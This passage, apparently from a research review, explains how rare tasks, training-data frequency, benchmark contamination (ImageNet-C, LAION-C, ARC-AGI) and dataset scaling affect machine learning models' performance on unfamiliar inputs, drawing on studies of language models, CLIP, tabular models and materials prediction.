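They also tested forgetting separately from frequency. They withheld a rare task for a fixed number of steps, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so the task's overall share of the training data stayed the same. With gaps of 1,280 steps, narrow models learned some of the task from each batch and lost nearly all of it before the next. Wide models retained enough between batches for their learning to accumulate. Longer gaps hurt models of every width, but they hurt narrow ones much more.

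### Why unlimited data may not be enough

Huang and colleagues also argue that small language models would miss part of their training distribution even with unlimited data. They start from an empirical formula for a language model's average loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. With P for the number of parameters and D for the amount of training data, the formula is

loss = L₀ + A/P^0.46 + B/D^0.51

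where L₀, A and B are constants. Unlimited data removes the last term but leaves A/P^0.46. For a model with ten times as many parameters, that term is only about 35% as large. The larger model therefore achieves a lower loss with a finite dataset, as long as its data term is less than the other 65%.

This is an extrapolation, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the power law need not hold at the limit. The formula also describes an average, so it can't identify which inputs the small model gets wrong. The argument that these inputs come mostly from rare or complex tasks relies on the theorem about utility, which assumes that tasks share no features. If a rare task can reuse features the model has already learned for a common task, it needs less additional capacity.

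### Rare tasks in language model training

Huang and colleagues next trained language models with the OLMo software, on up to 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the public text collection Dolma. The models nominally had 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. To control how often a task appeared, the team inserted two invented tasks that were unlikely to occur in ordinary text.

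Both tasks assign the numbers 0 to 99 to 100 randomly chosen tokens. In the comparison task, two of these tokens appear in a row, followed by a token that indicates whether the first has the lower number. In the modular addition task, the third token's number is the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, minus 100 if that sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible examples. Half were available for training, and the other half tested whether a model had learned the rule or only memorized the training examples.

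The insertion rate ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest rate, a full run of about 50,000 batches would contain roughly 5,000 insertions, enough to show each training example about once.

The larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples than the smaller models needed. They did well on held-out examples, so they had learned the rule. On modular addition, only larger models trained on the task often enough showed grokking, a delayed shift from memorizing examples to solving new ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that memorization can be a step toward learning a rare rule, because a model that retains individual examples for longer has more chance to find what they have in common.

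The spacing of examples mattered here too. When the team inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, the model ended with a higher loss on the task, even with the same total number of examples. Short gaps between insertions made almost no difference.

To look for interference, Huang and colleagues measured how closely the updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the comparison task, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the 1-billion-parameter model the average was 0.00008, so ordinary text hardly affected what the model had learned of the task. In the 20-million-parameter model it was 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, which they attribute to chance collisions between the two kinds of update.

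These runs support the account of forgetting, but no finite run can test the claim about unlimited data. Huang and colleagues did not test larger models, or models trained for much longer than usual for their size. They present their account as part of the explanation, since larger models can also represent more functions and may learn more from each example.

### Combining rare features

A model that retains rare features may handle inputs that combine them, even if no training example combined them. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2026), Zhou, Ma and Ge prove that a model can do this in a simple setting. Each input contains a few features from a very long list, and the correct answer is the sum of their values. The model must learn each feature's value from the training examples.

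Suppose each answer is the sum of its features' values, and many examples have taught a model that the common features A and B are worth 3 and 4. A single training example contains A, B and a rare feature R, and its answer is 9, so R must be worth 2. Another contains A and a second rare feature S, and its answer is 8, so S must be worth 5. The model can now answer correctly when R and S appear together.

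If R and S had appeared only once, in the same example, the model could have learned their total but not their separate values. The training method in the proof would split the total equally, giving each 3.5. The guarantee therefore holds only if most training examples contain at most one rare feature, which is likely when feature frequencies fall fast enough.

If the training answers are exact, the proof requires the feature frequencies to follow a power law with an exponent a above 1. The error then falls as n^(−(a−1)/a), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. This is the same rate as the missing mass. If the answers are noisy, the proof requires an exponent above 2. A rare feature that appears in only one example absorbs all of that example's noise, so a test input with t such features has an expected squared error of up to about σ²t, where σ² is the variance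 of the noise. The proof also assumes that features occur independently and that there are many more possible features than training examples.

Zhou and colleagues call these test inputs out-of-distribution because they designed the test source to make the rare features appear together. The training source could still produce each combination, but very rarely. The theorem does not cover features that the training source never produces.

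They then tested neural networks on images. Each input consisted of three handwritten digits, and the network had to predict their sum. The training set had 32,000 inputs, in which the digit 0 appeared 77,435 times and the digit 8 only 955 times. The number of 9s varied between experiments, but 9 was always the rarest digit. Every test input contained a 9 and two digits from 0 to 4, a combination mostly missing from the training set. Three networks that processed each digit separately and then combined the results did well. A fourth, which processed the three pictures as a single image, did much worse.

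For a harder test, Zhou and colleagues took ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and assigned them the values 0 to 9. Each character appeared in only one training input, and each test input contained two of the characters. They trained every network twice, once normally and once with strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that limits memorization.

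| How the network combines the three pictures | Test loss, normal training | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Adds three separate outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Linear layer over separate features | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two-layer network over separate features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Processes all three as one image | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The network in the last row also fitted its training data almost perfectly, so memorization was not enough without a suitable structure. In the other three, the designers had already separated the pictures, which removed much of the difficulty. The test also reused the exact Omniglot images from training, so it measured whether a network could combine stored examples, not whether it could recognize a new drawing of a character it had seen once. Weight decay may also have harmed the networks in ways other than limiting memorization. Zhou and colleagues add that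 memorizing can hurt when a rare feature has the wrong label or happens to appear with an unrelated one.

### Frequency and accuracy in web-scale data

Datasets of captioned web pictures allow a broader comparison between how often a concept appears and how well a model handles it. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns to match pictures with their captions. It can then classify a picture by comparing it with the possible labels, without further training on them. Developers call this zero-shot classification, although the captions may have mentioned the concepts many times.

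In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao and colleagues counted how often concepts appeared in four image-text datasets, the largest with about 400 million pictures. They compared these counts with the accuracy of CLIP models on 17 classification datasets, and examined image retrieval and generation as well. Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency added roughly the same number of percentage points to accuracy. If a concept gained 10 points per tenfold increase, raising its accuracy from 30% to 60% would take 1,000 times as many examples.

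Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes by frequency in several web datasets and compared the ranking with accuracy on each class. The correlation between frequency and accuracy was weaker for CLIP than for classifiers trained directly on labels, and it fell further as the datasets grew.

The two results are compatible. Average accuracy can rise steadily with frequency while individual classes vary widely around the trend, and a rank correlation measures how consistently classes follow the trend, not how steep it is. The studies also tested different concepts, since Udandarao and colleagues looked well beyond ImageNet's classes.

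Part of CLIP's tolerance of imbalanced data comes from its training task. An ordinary ImageNet classifier chooses among all 1,000 labels at every step, so common classes always compete with rare ones. CLIP only has to match the pictures and captions in the current batch. In Wen and colleagues' controlled tests, a batch of 1,024 pairs covered only about 600 classes. When they trained an ordinary classifier on a random subset of the labels at each step, it became much less biased toward common classes. About 100 labels at a time worked best. Huang and colleagues' remedy for interference is similar, but it relies on a larger model rather than a change to the training task.

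More descriptive captions and more varied pictures also helped, as did concepts beyond the 1,000 classes. But when Wen and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on about 450,000 pictures and cut some classes to a single picture, it failed on those classes. It did much better with a text component from a CLIP model already trained on a far larger dataset. That dataset probably contained the names of the rare classes many times, so the classes were rare only in the new training set.

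Frequent concepts in web data may also be easier to recognize, so neither CLIP study could isolate the effect of frequency for natural concepts. In later experiments with OLMo, Huang and colleagues varied how often the same task appeared. The language models learned the task better when it appeared more often, and larger models needed to see it less often. Wen and colleagues had suggested that models that generate text or images may be more sensitive to rarity than CLIP.

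Low accuracy on a class doesn't always mean that the class was rare. ImageNet has separate labels for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and more pictures won't settle which one is correct for a given photograph. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, Levi (2026) analyzes a simple linear model in which some inputs have much more variable answers than others. More training data makes repeated attempts improve results faster on the hard inputs, but only up to a limit set by how variable the answers are.

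## Whether tests of unfamiliar inputs are still unfamiliar

Test pictures are OOD only relative to a particular training source, so the same pictures can stop being OOD when the training data changes. A high score may then reflect training on similar pictures and be weak evidence of how the model would handle a new kind.

### How ImageNet-C became familiar

In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by damaging photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which developers keep separate from the training set. They added noise, blur, simulated weather and digital flaws such as heavy compression, each at several levels of severity. ImageNet's training photographs are mostly clean, so a classifier trained on them had little chance to learn what a dog looks like through heavy noise.

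LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, had no comparable human screening. Li and colleagues searched it for the names of the ImageNet-C distortions and easily found similar pictures. A model trained on LAION can therefore encounter these distortions in training, though rarely, while ImageNet contains almost none.

Developers can also make a test familiar without collecting new pictures. Many train on altered copies of their photographs, a technique called data augmentation. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, which found that some alterations meant to make models more robust worked well only because they resembled the ImageNet-C distortions.

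A familiar test also distinguishes less well between models. Li and colleagues took 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C and compared those scores with the models' scores on a new test, LAION-C. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about one in six pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on the two tests.

### Six distortions designed to be new

LAION-C consists of six distortions that Li and colleagues thought unlikely to occur even in a web collection:

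- Mosaic replaces each tile of a photograph with another small picture of similar average color.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its color channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture in short colored strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

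They applied each distortion at five levels to 273 photographs for each of 16 broad labels, such as bird, boat and chair. This gave about 131,000 test pictures, on which random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

Li and colleagues had three reasons to think these pictures less familiar than ImageNet-C. They could easily find web pictures that resembled the old distortions. Models also found LAION-C harder than a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 labels. And LAION-C was further from the training data on a measure called the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To calculate it, a researcher converts every picture into a list of numbers, its features, and compares the features of the two collections:

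FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two collections, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The distance is zero when μ₁ = μ₂ and Σ₁ = Σ₂. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

This is good evidence that LAION-C images differ from typical web pictures, but FID is poor at detecting whether a model has seen a few similar images in training. If one LAION picture in 10,000 were a mosaic of the same kind, the averages would hardly change, yet the collection would contain 40,000 such mosaics. Difficulty is also an imperfect guide to unfamiliarity, because a picture can be hard to recognize when too little of the object is visible. At the highest distortion level, Stickers and Geometric Shapes hide more than 90% of the object.

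Li and colleagues tested whether the distorted pictures in LAION-C were still recognizable. They took a CLIP model trained on two billion LAION pictures and then on ImageNet, and trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the six distortions. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from about 57% to 88%, so most of the test pictures still contained enough information to classify them. The gain also gives a rough idea of how much training directly on the distortions could add to a score.

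### Models against people

For comparison, Li and colleagues recruited 20 students and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The other 19 each classified 600 pictures in a darkened room, for 11,400 trials in total. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had another 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practiced on different distortions, so the ones in the main test were new to them.

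The table compares their best results with those of the best of the 58 vision models that Li and colleagues tested. It also shows how the extra training affected the CLIP model. All figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the five levels.

| Distortion | Best person | Best model | CLIP model before extra training | CLIP model after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
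| Glitched | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |

The best single model, from the EVA family, averaged 67.5% across all six distortions. The average person scored 47.0%. The best human scores averaged 55.2%, but they came from several people, because each participant saw only two of the distortions. A ResNet-50, an older type of network, trained only on ImageNet, scored 19.9%.

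These results suggest that models can do well on distortions they have not already seen. The best model had probably never seen these six, and it still scored about 20 points below the CLIP model that was trained on them. However, Li and colleagues suggest that models may cope with covered pictures because of masked image modeling, a training method that hides parts of a picture and makes the model reconstruct them. If so, that training gave those models practice at something like Stickers and Geometric Shapes.

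The models also made different mistakes from the people. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of pictures that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 60% of the time would agree on 52% of pictures by chance. If they agreed on 70%, κ would be 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. The κ between people and models never rose much above 0.4.

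Part of the difference probably comes from the background. Some models named objects that stickers almost completely covered, apparently by using the scenery that was still visible. Such a model can beat people on LAION-C and still fail when a familiar object appears in an unusual place, which the test doesn't measure.

### Removing the close matches

Li and colleagues made new test pictures and left the training data alone. With a public training set, researchers can instead remove training pictures that resemble those in an existing test, then retrain the model. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* Their tests included ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes. Models trained on ImageNet photographs do badly on these drawings, while CLIP does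 well.

An obvious explanation was that LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test drawings, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was right on up to 69% of the drawings with duplicates in the training data, but on only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

To test this explanation, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a similarity score s(t, x) between a test picture t and a training picture x, based on CLIP's own features. For each test drawing, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and treated its score as a ceiling. They then deleted every LAION picture that exceeded the ceiling:

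delete x if s(t, x) > max s(t, y) over all ImageNet training pictures y, for any test picture t

The starting set combined ImageNet with a version of LAION without most of its duplicates, for about 201 million pictures. The rule removed 8.3 million of them, or 4%, so that the remaining data had no closer match to any test drawing than ImageNet did. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the remaining pictures scored 44.78% on the drawings, down from 50.21% with the full set. A typical ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14%.

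Close matches therefore accounted for about 5 points of a 36-point advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues credited the rest to the size and diversity of LAION, but noted that many drawings of other objects remained in the training data. The model might have recognized a drawn dog by combining what it had learned from photographs of dogs and drawings of cats.

They also found that the size of the training set alone was a poor guide to performance. Removing about 100 million of the pictures least similar to a test barely changed accuracy, whereas removing the most similar ones reduced it much faster than removing pictures at random.

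### Removing a whole style

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by much the same team, tested this possibility a year later. The researchers tried to remove every drawing, painting and similar picture from the training data, whatever its subject. They called these pictures renditions and classified images mainly by texture, counting those with fine surface detail as natural and those with flat or simplified textures as renditions.

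They labeled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand, with help from a rough classifier, and used most of them to train better classifiers. They then used a strict threshold to select 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions, which left out most of the ambiguous pictures. They also cleaned the test sets, because several supposed collections of renditions contained photographs.

They trained CLIP from scratch on four sets of about 57 million pictures and tested each model on several cleaned collections:

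| Training set | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Natural pictures, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random LAION pictures | 36.99% | 39.58% |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions when its training data contained none, although it was slightly more accurate on natural pictures than the model trained on random pictures. Relative to each model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, its accuracy on renditions fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models.

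In the two middle rows, replacing natural pictures with clear renditions was enough to restore the accuracy, with the total number of pictures unchanged. The first model's low accuracy therefore wasn't due to the loss of collages and other mixed images, which the strict threshold removed along with the renditions. The classifiers made some mistakes, so a few renditions probably remained in the first training set, and accuracy on a completely absent style might be lower than 17.81%.

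The 2023 and 2024 results seem to conflict because the experiments removed different things. The 2023 experiment removed close matches to all six tests from one training set, but at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, or more than 11 million, were still renditions. In the terms used for the reserve, the test drawings became unseen cases, because the training source could still produce drawings like them, and CLIP coped well. The 2024 experiment took drawings out of the source, which made the test drawings OOD, and CLIP coped badly.

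This fits Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding that models can combine features they have learned separately, as long as the training data contains each feature. Models that started with more natural pictures also needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

More natural pictures did not make up for the missing style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million pictures. At every size, the model trained on natural pictures was about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as one trained on random LAION pictures. They expect the ratio to hold for larger datasets, but they are extrapolating from one size of CLIP model and one pair of styles.

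Models may have done so much better on LAION-C because it tests new distortions rather than a new style. Its test pictures began as photographs, and fragments with ordinary texture and color often survive the damage, whereas a line drawing has no such fragments. The raw scores on LAION-C and ImageNet-Sketch are also not comparable, because LAION-C has only 16 broad labels and ImageNet-Sketch has 1,000 narrower ones.

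### Puzzles that models learned to expect

Designers can also try to make the task itself new. In 2019 François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a person or program sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help.

ARC-AGI-1 was hard for language models for about five years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, states that larger pretraining runs did little to improve scores. The base models of March 2026 still did poorly. Scores rose when developers built models that reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

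The foundation believes that training data later came to resemble the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, though less directly than it did the images in ImageNet-C. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of puzzles, a new one may be so close to something in the training data that the model needs little new reasoning to solve it. This can happen even if the private test puzzles stay secret.

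The foundation's evidence for this comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colors. Its reasoning nevertheless included the colors that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. This strongly suggests that the training data contained ARC-AGI material, but it does not show how much that material added to the score.

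### New games

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a replacement designed to resist this kind of coverage. The replacement consists of short games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. They also avoid words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go".

The foundation published only 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It deliberately made the private games out-of-distribution relative to the public ones, with different mechanics and greater difficulty. It also checked that games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

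The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level,

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model used. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for that level, and the foundation stops a model at five times the human count, where the score would be 4%. Later levels carry more weight. A total of 0.50% therefore does not mean that a model won one game in 200.

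Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 achieved that score, the best at the release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July, The Decoder reported. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on 55 of the private games, using the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and controls what the model can carry from one turn to the next. The Standard harness lets a model keep notes it writes for itself.

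### Why data volume cannot explain the rise alone

These scores come from different models, and their developers changed much more than the amount of training data. ARC Prize tests finished models, so it cannot vary the data while holding everything else fixed, as the CLIP experiments did. It can, however, run one model under different conditions. Astra's score changed greatly with the harness and with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

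| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. All twelve scores come from the same model, so differences in training data cannot explain why they range from 17.5% to 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar improvement for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when the company kept the model's reasoning between turns and condensed its history.

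A human-designed harness can have an even larger effect on a single game. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one public game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around a few other public games. On another public game, it scored 0.0% with and without that harness. The foundation concluded that the model could read the grids and use the controls, but that strategies built for some games did not reliably work on others, so the foundation treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies.

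Training data could still have contributed. A developer could train a model on many invented games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, a practice the foundation calls domain-specific overfitting. Records of play are also plentiful. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's earlier review of how models fail, counted more than a million games played. The private games might still differ from all of that material, but Astra played the games the foundation uses to test models over the internet, and the foundation admits that this testing carries a small risk of leaks.

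Astra's notes give some evidence that it worked out rules as it played. It recorded objects, positions and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which would be unlikely if it had no grasp of the rules. But training on thousands of similar games could also teach a model to take useful notes and find rules quickly, so we can't tell from the notes how unfamiliar the games were.

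ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. ARC Prize can compare its private games with its public ones, but not with Astra's training data, which OpenAI has not published. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could remove renditions from LAION and retrain CLIP only because that dataset is public.

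## How error on new kinds of input changes with more training data

The CLIP models trained only on natural pictures stayed at about the same relative disadvantage on drawings as their training sets grew. Results varied more in experiments with tabular data, crystals and storms. With more training data, error on inputs from a different source can fall, level off or rise, and it sometimes rises while error on familiar inputs keeps falling.

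### Accuracy on the line

Researchers can compare in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by testing many models on both kinds of input and plotting one point per model. If the points lie near a rising line, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, credit this observation, called "accuracy on the line", to a 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues.

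The line compares models, so it doesn't by itself establish how adding data affects accuracy. But more training data usually improves ID accuracy, and if the improved models stay on the line, their OOD accuracy improves too. A developer could then get better results on new kinds of input by collecting more data of the kind already in the training set. The gap between the two accuracies may remain, though. If a model's ID accuracy rose from 80% to 90% and its OOD accuracy rose from 50% to 60%, it would still be 30 points less accurate on new kinds of input.

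The line relating ID to OOD performance can also slope downward. Rubachev and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Teney and colleagues that found inverse relationships on real datasets. They also cite Sanyal and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 about "accuracy on the wrong line" and traced it to label noise (wrong labels in the training data) and nuisance features (parts of the input with no real bearing on the answer). Under these conditions, more data can improve ID performance and worsen OOD performance.

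A small example shows how a classifier can rely more on misleading features as its training data grows. Suppose the classifier has to tell deer from boar, which are equally common. The animal's shape indicates the correct species in 80% of pictures at every site. Each picture also has nine background features, such as a fallen log or a patch of tall grass. Each of these indicates the correct species 60% of the time at the reserve's existing cameras, because deer and boar there favor different spots, but only 40% of the time at a new site. Errors in the ten features are independent of one another.

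With 25 training pictures, a useless feature's observed success rate typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points by chance. The shape's 80% success rate usually stands out from that variation and a background feature's 60% usually doesn't, so a cautious learner relies on the shape. With 2,500 pictures, the variation shrinks to about 1 point, and all nine background features stand out. The best rule for the existing cameras is then a weighted vote in which each feature's weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its success rate. The shape's weight is 1.39 and each background feature's is 0.41, so the background outweighs the shape when at least seven of the nine features disagree with it.

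| Features the classifier uses | Accuracy at existing cameras | Accuracy at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only (small training set) | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Shape and background (large training set) | 82.6% | 62.0% |

The larger training set raises the score by 2.6 points at the existing cameras and lowers it by 18 points at the new site. A developer who tested only at the existing cameras would choose the classifier trained on the larger set.

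Wrong labels also lead a model to use the background, which would add no information if the animal's shape always predicted the label. When a volunteer labels a deer "boar", the animal's shape doesn't explain the label, so a flexible model that fits all its training labels has to use incidental details of that picture. A larger training set from the same source contains more of these wrong labels.

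### Eight tables with up to ten million rows

Rubachev and colleagues looked for these effects in tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns. Their eight tasks include predicting cooking times, flight delays, the weather and bank fraud. They kept each task's features and test sets fixed and repeatedly doubled the training set from 10,000 examples to 5.12 million, then used a final set of around ten million for most tasks. The OOD test came from a later period than the training data in seven tasks, and from a separate group of queries in the eighth, a web search task. The ID test used rows held back from the original training data.

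More data reduced out-of-distribution error for most models and tasks, but by very different amounts. Predictions of a financial market hardly improved after about a million examples. In the fraud task, only about 0.5% of the test transactions were fraudulent, so the team used average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a model for ranking real frauds above other transactions. For LightGBM, a method that adds up many small decision trees, the score rose from 0.025 with 10,000 examples to 0.087 with the full training set.

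The next table gives OOD errors for two tasks and two kinds of model. The error is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network trained for one task. Kumo is a family of tabular foundation models trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. They take the training examples as part of their input, called the context, and predict values for new rows without changing their parameters.

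| Training examples | Weather: MLP | Weather: Kumo large | Cooking time: MLP | Cooking time: Kumo large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6647 | 1.5285 | 0.4897 | 0.4850 |
| 80,000 | 1.5720 | 1.4467 | 0.4847 | 0.4825 |
| 640,000 | 1.4851 | 1.4006 | 0.4805 | 0.4852 |
| Full set (9 million or more) | 1.4433 | not tested | 0.4764 | not tested |

The MLP's error fell by 13% on the weather task and 2.7% on cooking times. Kumo's largest model improved steadily on weather, but its error on cooking times was lowest with 80,000 examples and by 640,000 had risen enough to cancel its earlier improvement. The rise is only 0.6%, but that is about nine times the standard deviation between repeated runs. The smallest Kumo model's error on the same task kept falling, from 0.4855 to 0.4808, so the rise isn't a general property of foundation models. Rubachev and colleagues do not rank the two approaches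 because foundation models can currently handle only about a million examples.

### How the choice of model changes the result

The MLP results in the table also depend on how the researchers chose each model. Developers usually train many versions with different settings and keep the one that does best on validation data. They also use this data to decide when to stop training. For the results above, Rubachev and colleagues used validation data from the shifted source, such as a later period. They then repeated the experiment for MLPs and LightGBM with ID validation data, using the same training sets and trying the same number of settings.

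With small training sets, the switch usually made little difference. With about a million examples or more, models chosen on in-distribution (ID) validation data could keep improving on the ID test while getting worse on the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. This was clearest for MLPs predicting weather, flight delays and cooking times. LightGBM's OOD error usually fell less than before or rose slightly. When the team chose models on shifted validation data, OOD performance generally improved or leveled off, though ID performance was sometimes worse.

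A larger experiment offers a partial explanation. The team trained 95,700 MLPs with roughly 10,000 to 10 million parameters and looked at which sizes did best on each kind of data. Larger models did better on ID tests, and their advantage grew with the training set. On OOD tests, size gave little consistent benefit, and on most tasks a model with around 100,000 parameters could match the best result. As the training set grew, the models that did best on ID validation data therefore differed more and more from those that did best on OOD validation data. Large models may have used their extra capacity to learn patterns that held only in the training period, like the background features in the deer example, but the experiment didn't identify those patterns. Smaller models may also do worse on rare tasks, since narrow models retained them poorly in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

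Choosing a model in this way requires labeled examples from conditions close to those where it will be used. In the cooking-time task, the validation examples came from December 21–27, 2023, and the test period began on December 28. This is realistic for a company that retrains its model every week, but it protects much less against changes that don't yet appear in any recorded data.

### New elements that resemble old ones

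A test can be easy for a model even when the training data excludes the whole category being tested. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict a material's formation energy, the energy change when the material forms from its elements. For each of more than 700 tests, they trained models on data that left out one kind of material, such as all materials that contain magnesium or all crystals with a certain symmetry, and then tested them on that kind.

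Most of these tests were easy. The team measured performance with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. When they left out one element at a time from a database of 146,000 materials, a neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on 85% of the elements. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so on 68%. Both scored below zero on hydrogen and fluorine.

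To explain the difference, Li, Rubungo and colleagues distinguished two senses of OOD. A test set is statistically OOD if the distribution of some attribute, such as the elements present, differs from the training set. It is representationally OOD if its materials lie outside the region that the training materials occupy in the model's representation, the list of numbers by which the model describes each material. They compressed these lists to two coordinates and estimated the density of training materials around each test material x:

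density(x) = (1/n) Σ_i K(x − x_i)

where x_1 to x_n are the positions of the training materials and K is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at zero. They used a density of 0.001 as the dividing line between materials inside and outside the training range.

| What the training set lacked | Share of test materials inside the training range |
|---|---|
| Elements from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
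| Materials with five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

The models could handle most missing elements because their inputs described atoms by properties such as electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts electrons) and position in the periodic table. An element absent from training could therefore fall between elements that were present, so the models could predict its behavior by interpolation. A language model that treated each element's symbol as a separate piece of text could not use similarities between elements as easily, and it did worst on most of the missing-element tests despite good in-distribution scores. The density measure is only a rough guide, since some materials in dense regions still had large errors. But within the difficult oxygen test, R² was above 0.9 for materials inside the range and close to zero for those outside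 it.

### When more materials made predictions worse

The distinction matters for scaling because the learning curves differed. Li, Rubungo and colleagues trained ALIGNN on random samples of different sizes, all of which excluded the kind of material held out for testing. Error on familiar materials fell consistently as the samples grew. Error on materials with five or more elements also fell, and it was lower than the error on familiar materials, which is further evidence that these test materials lay inside the training range.

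For fluorine, out-of-distribution error was already high with 100 training examples, and it kept rising as the training set grew to 100,000. For hydrogen, error fell at first and then rose. On a database of about a million materials, error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million examples. The model's capacity wasn't the limit, because the model kept improving on familiar materials.

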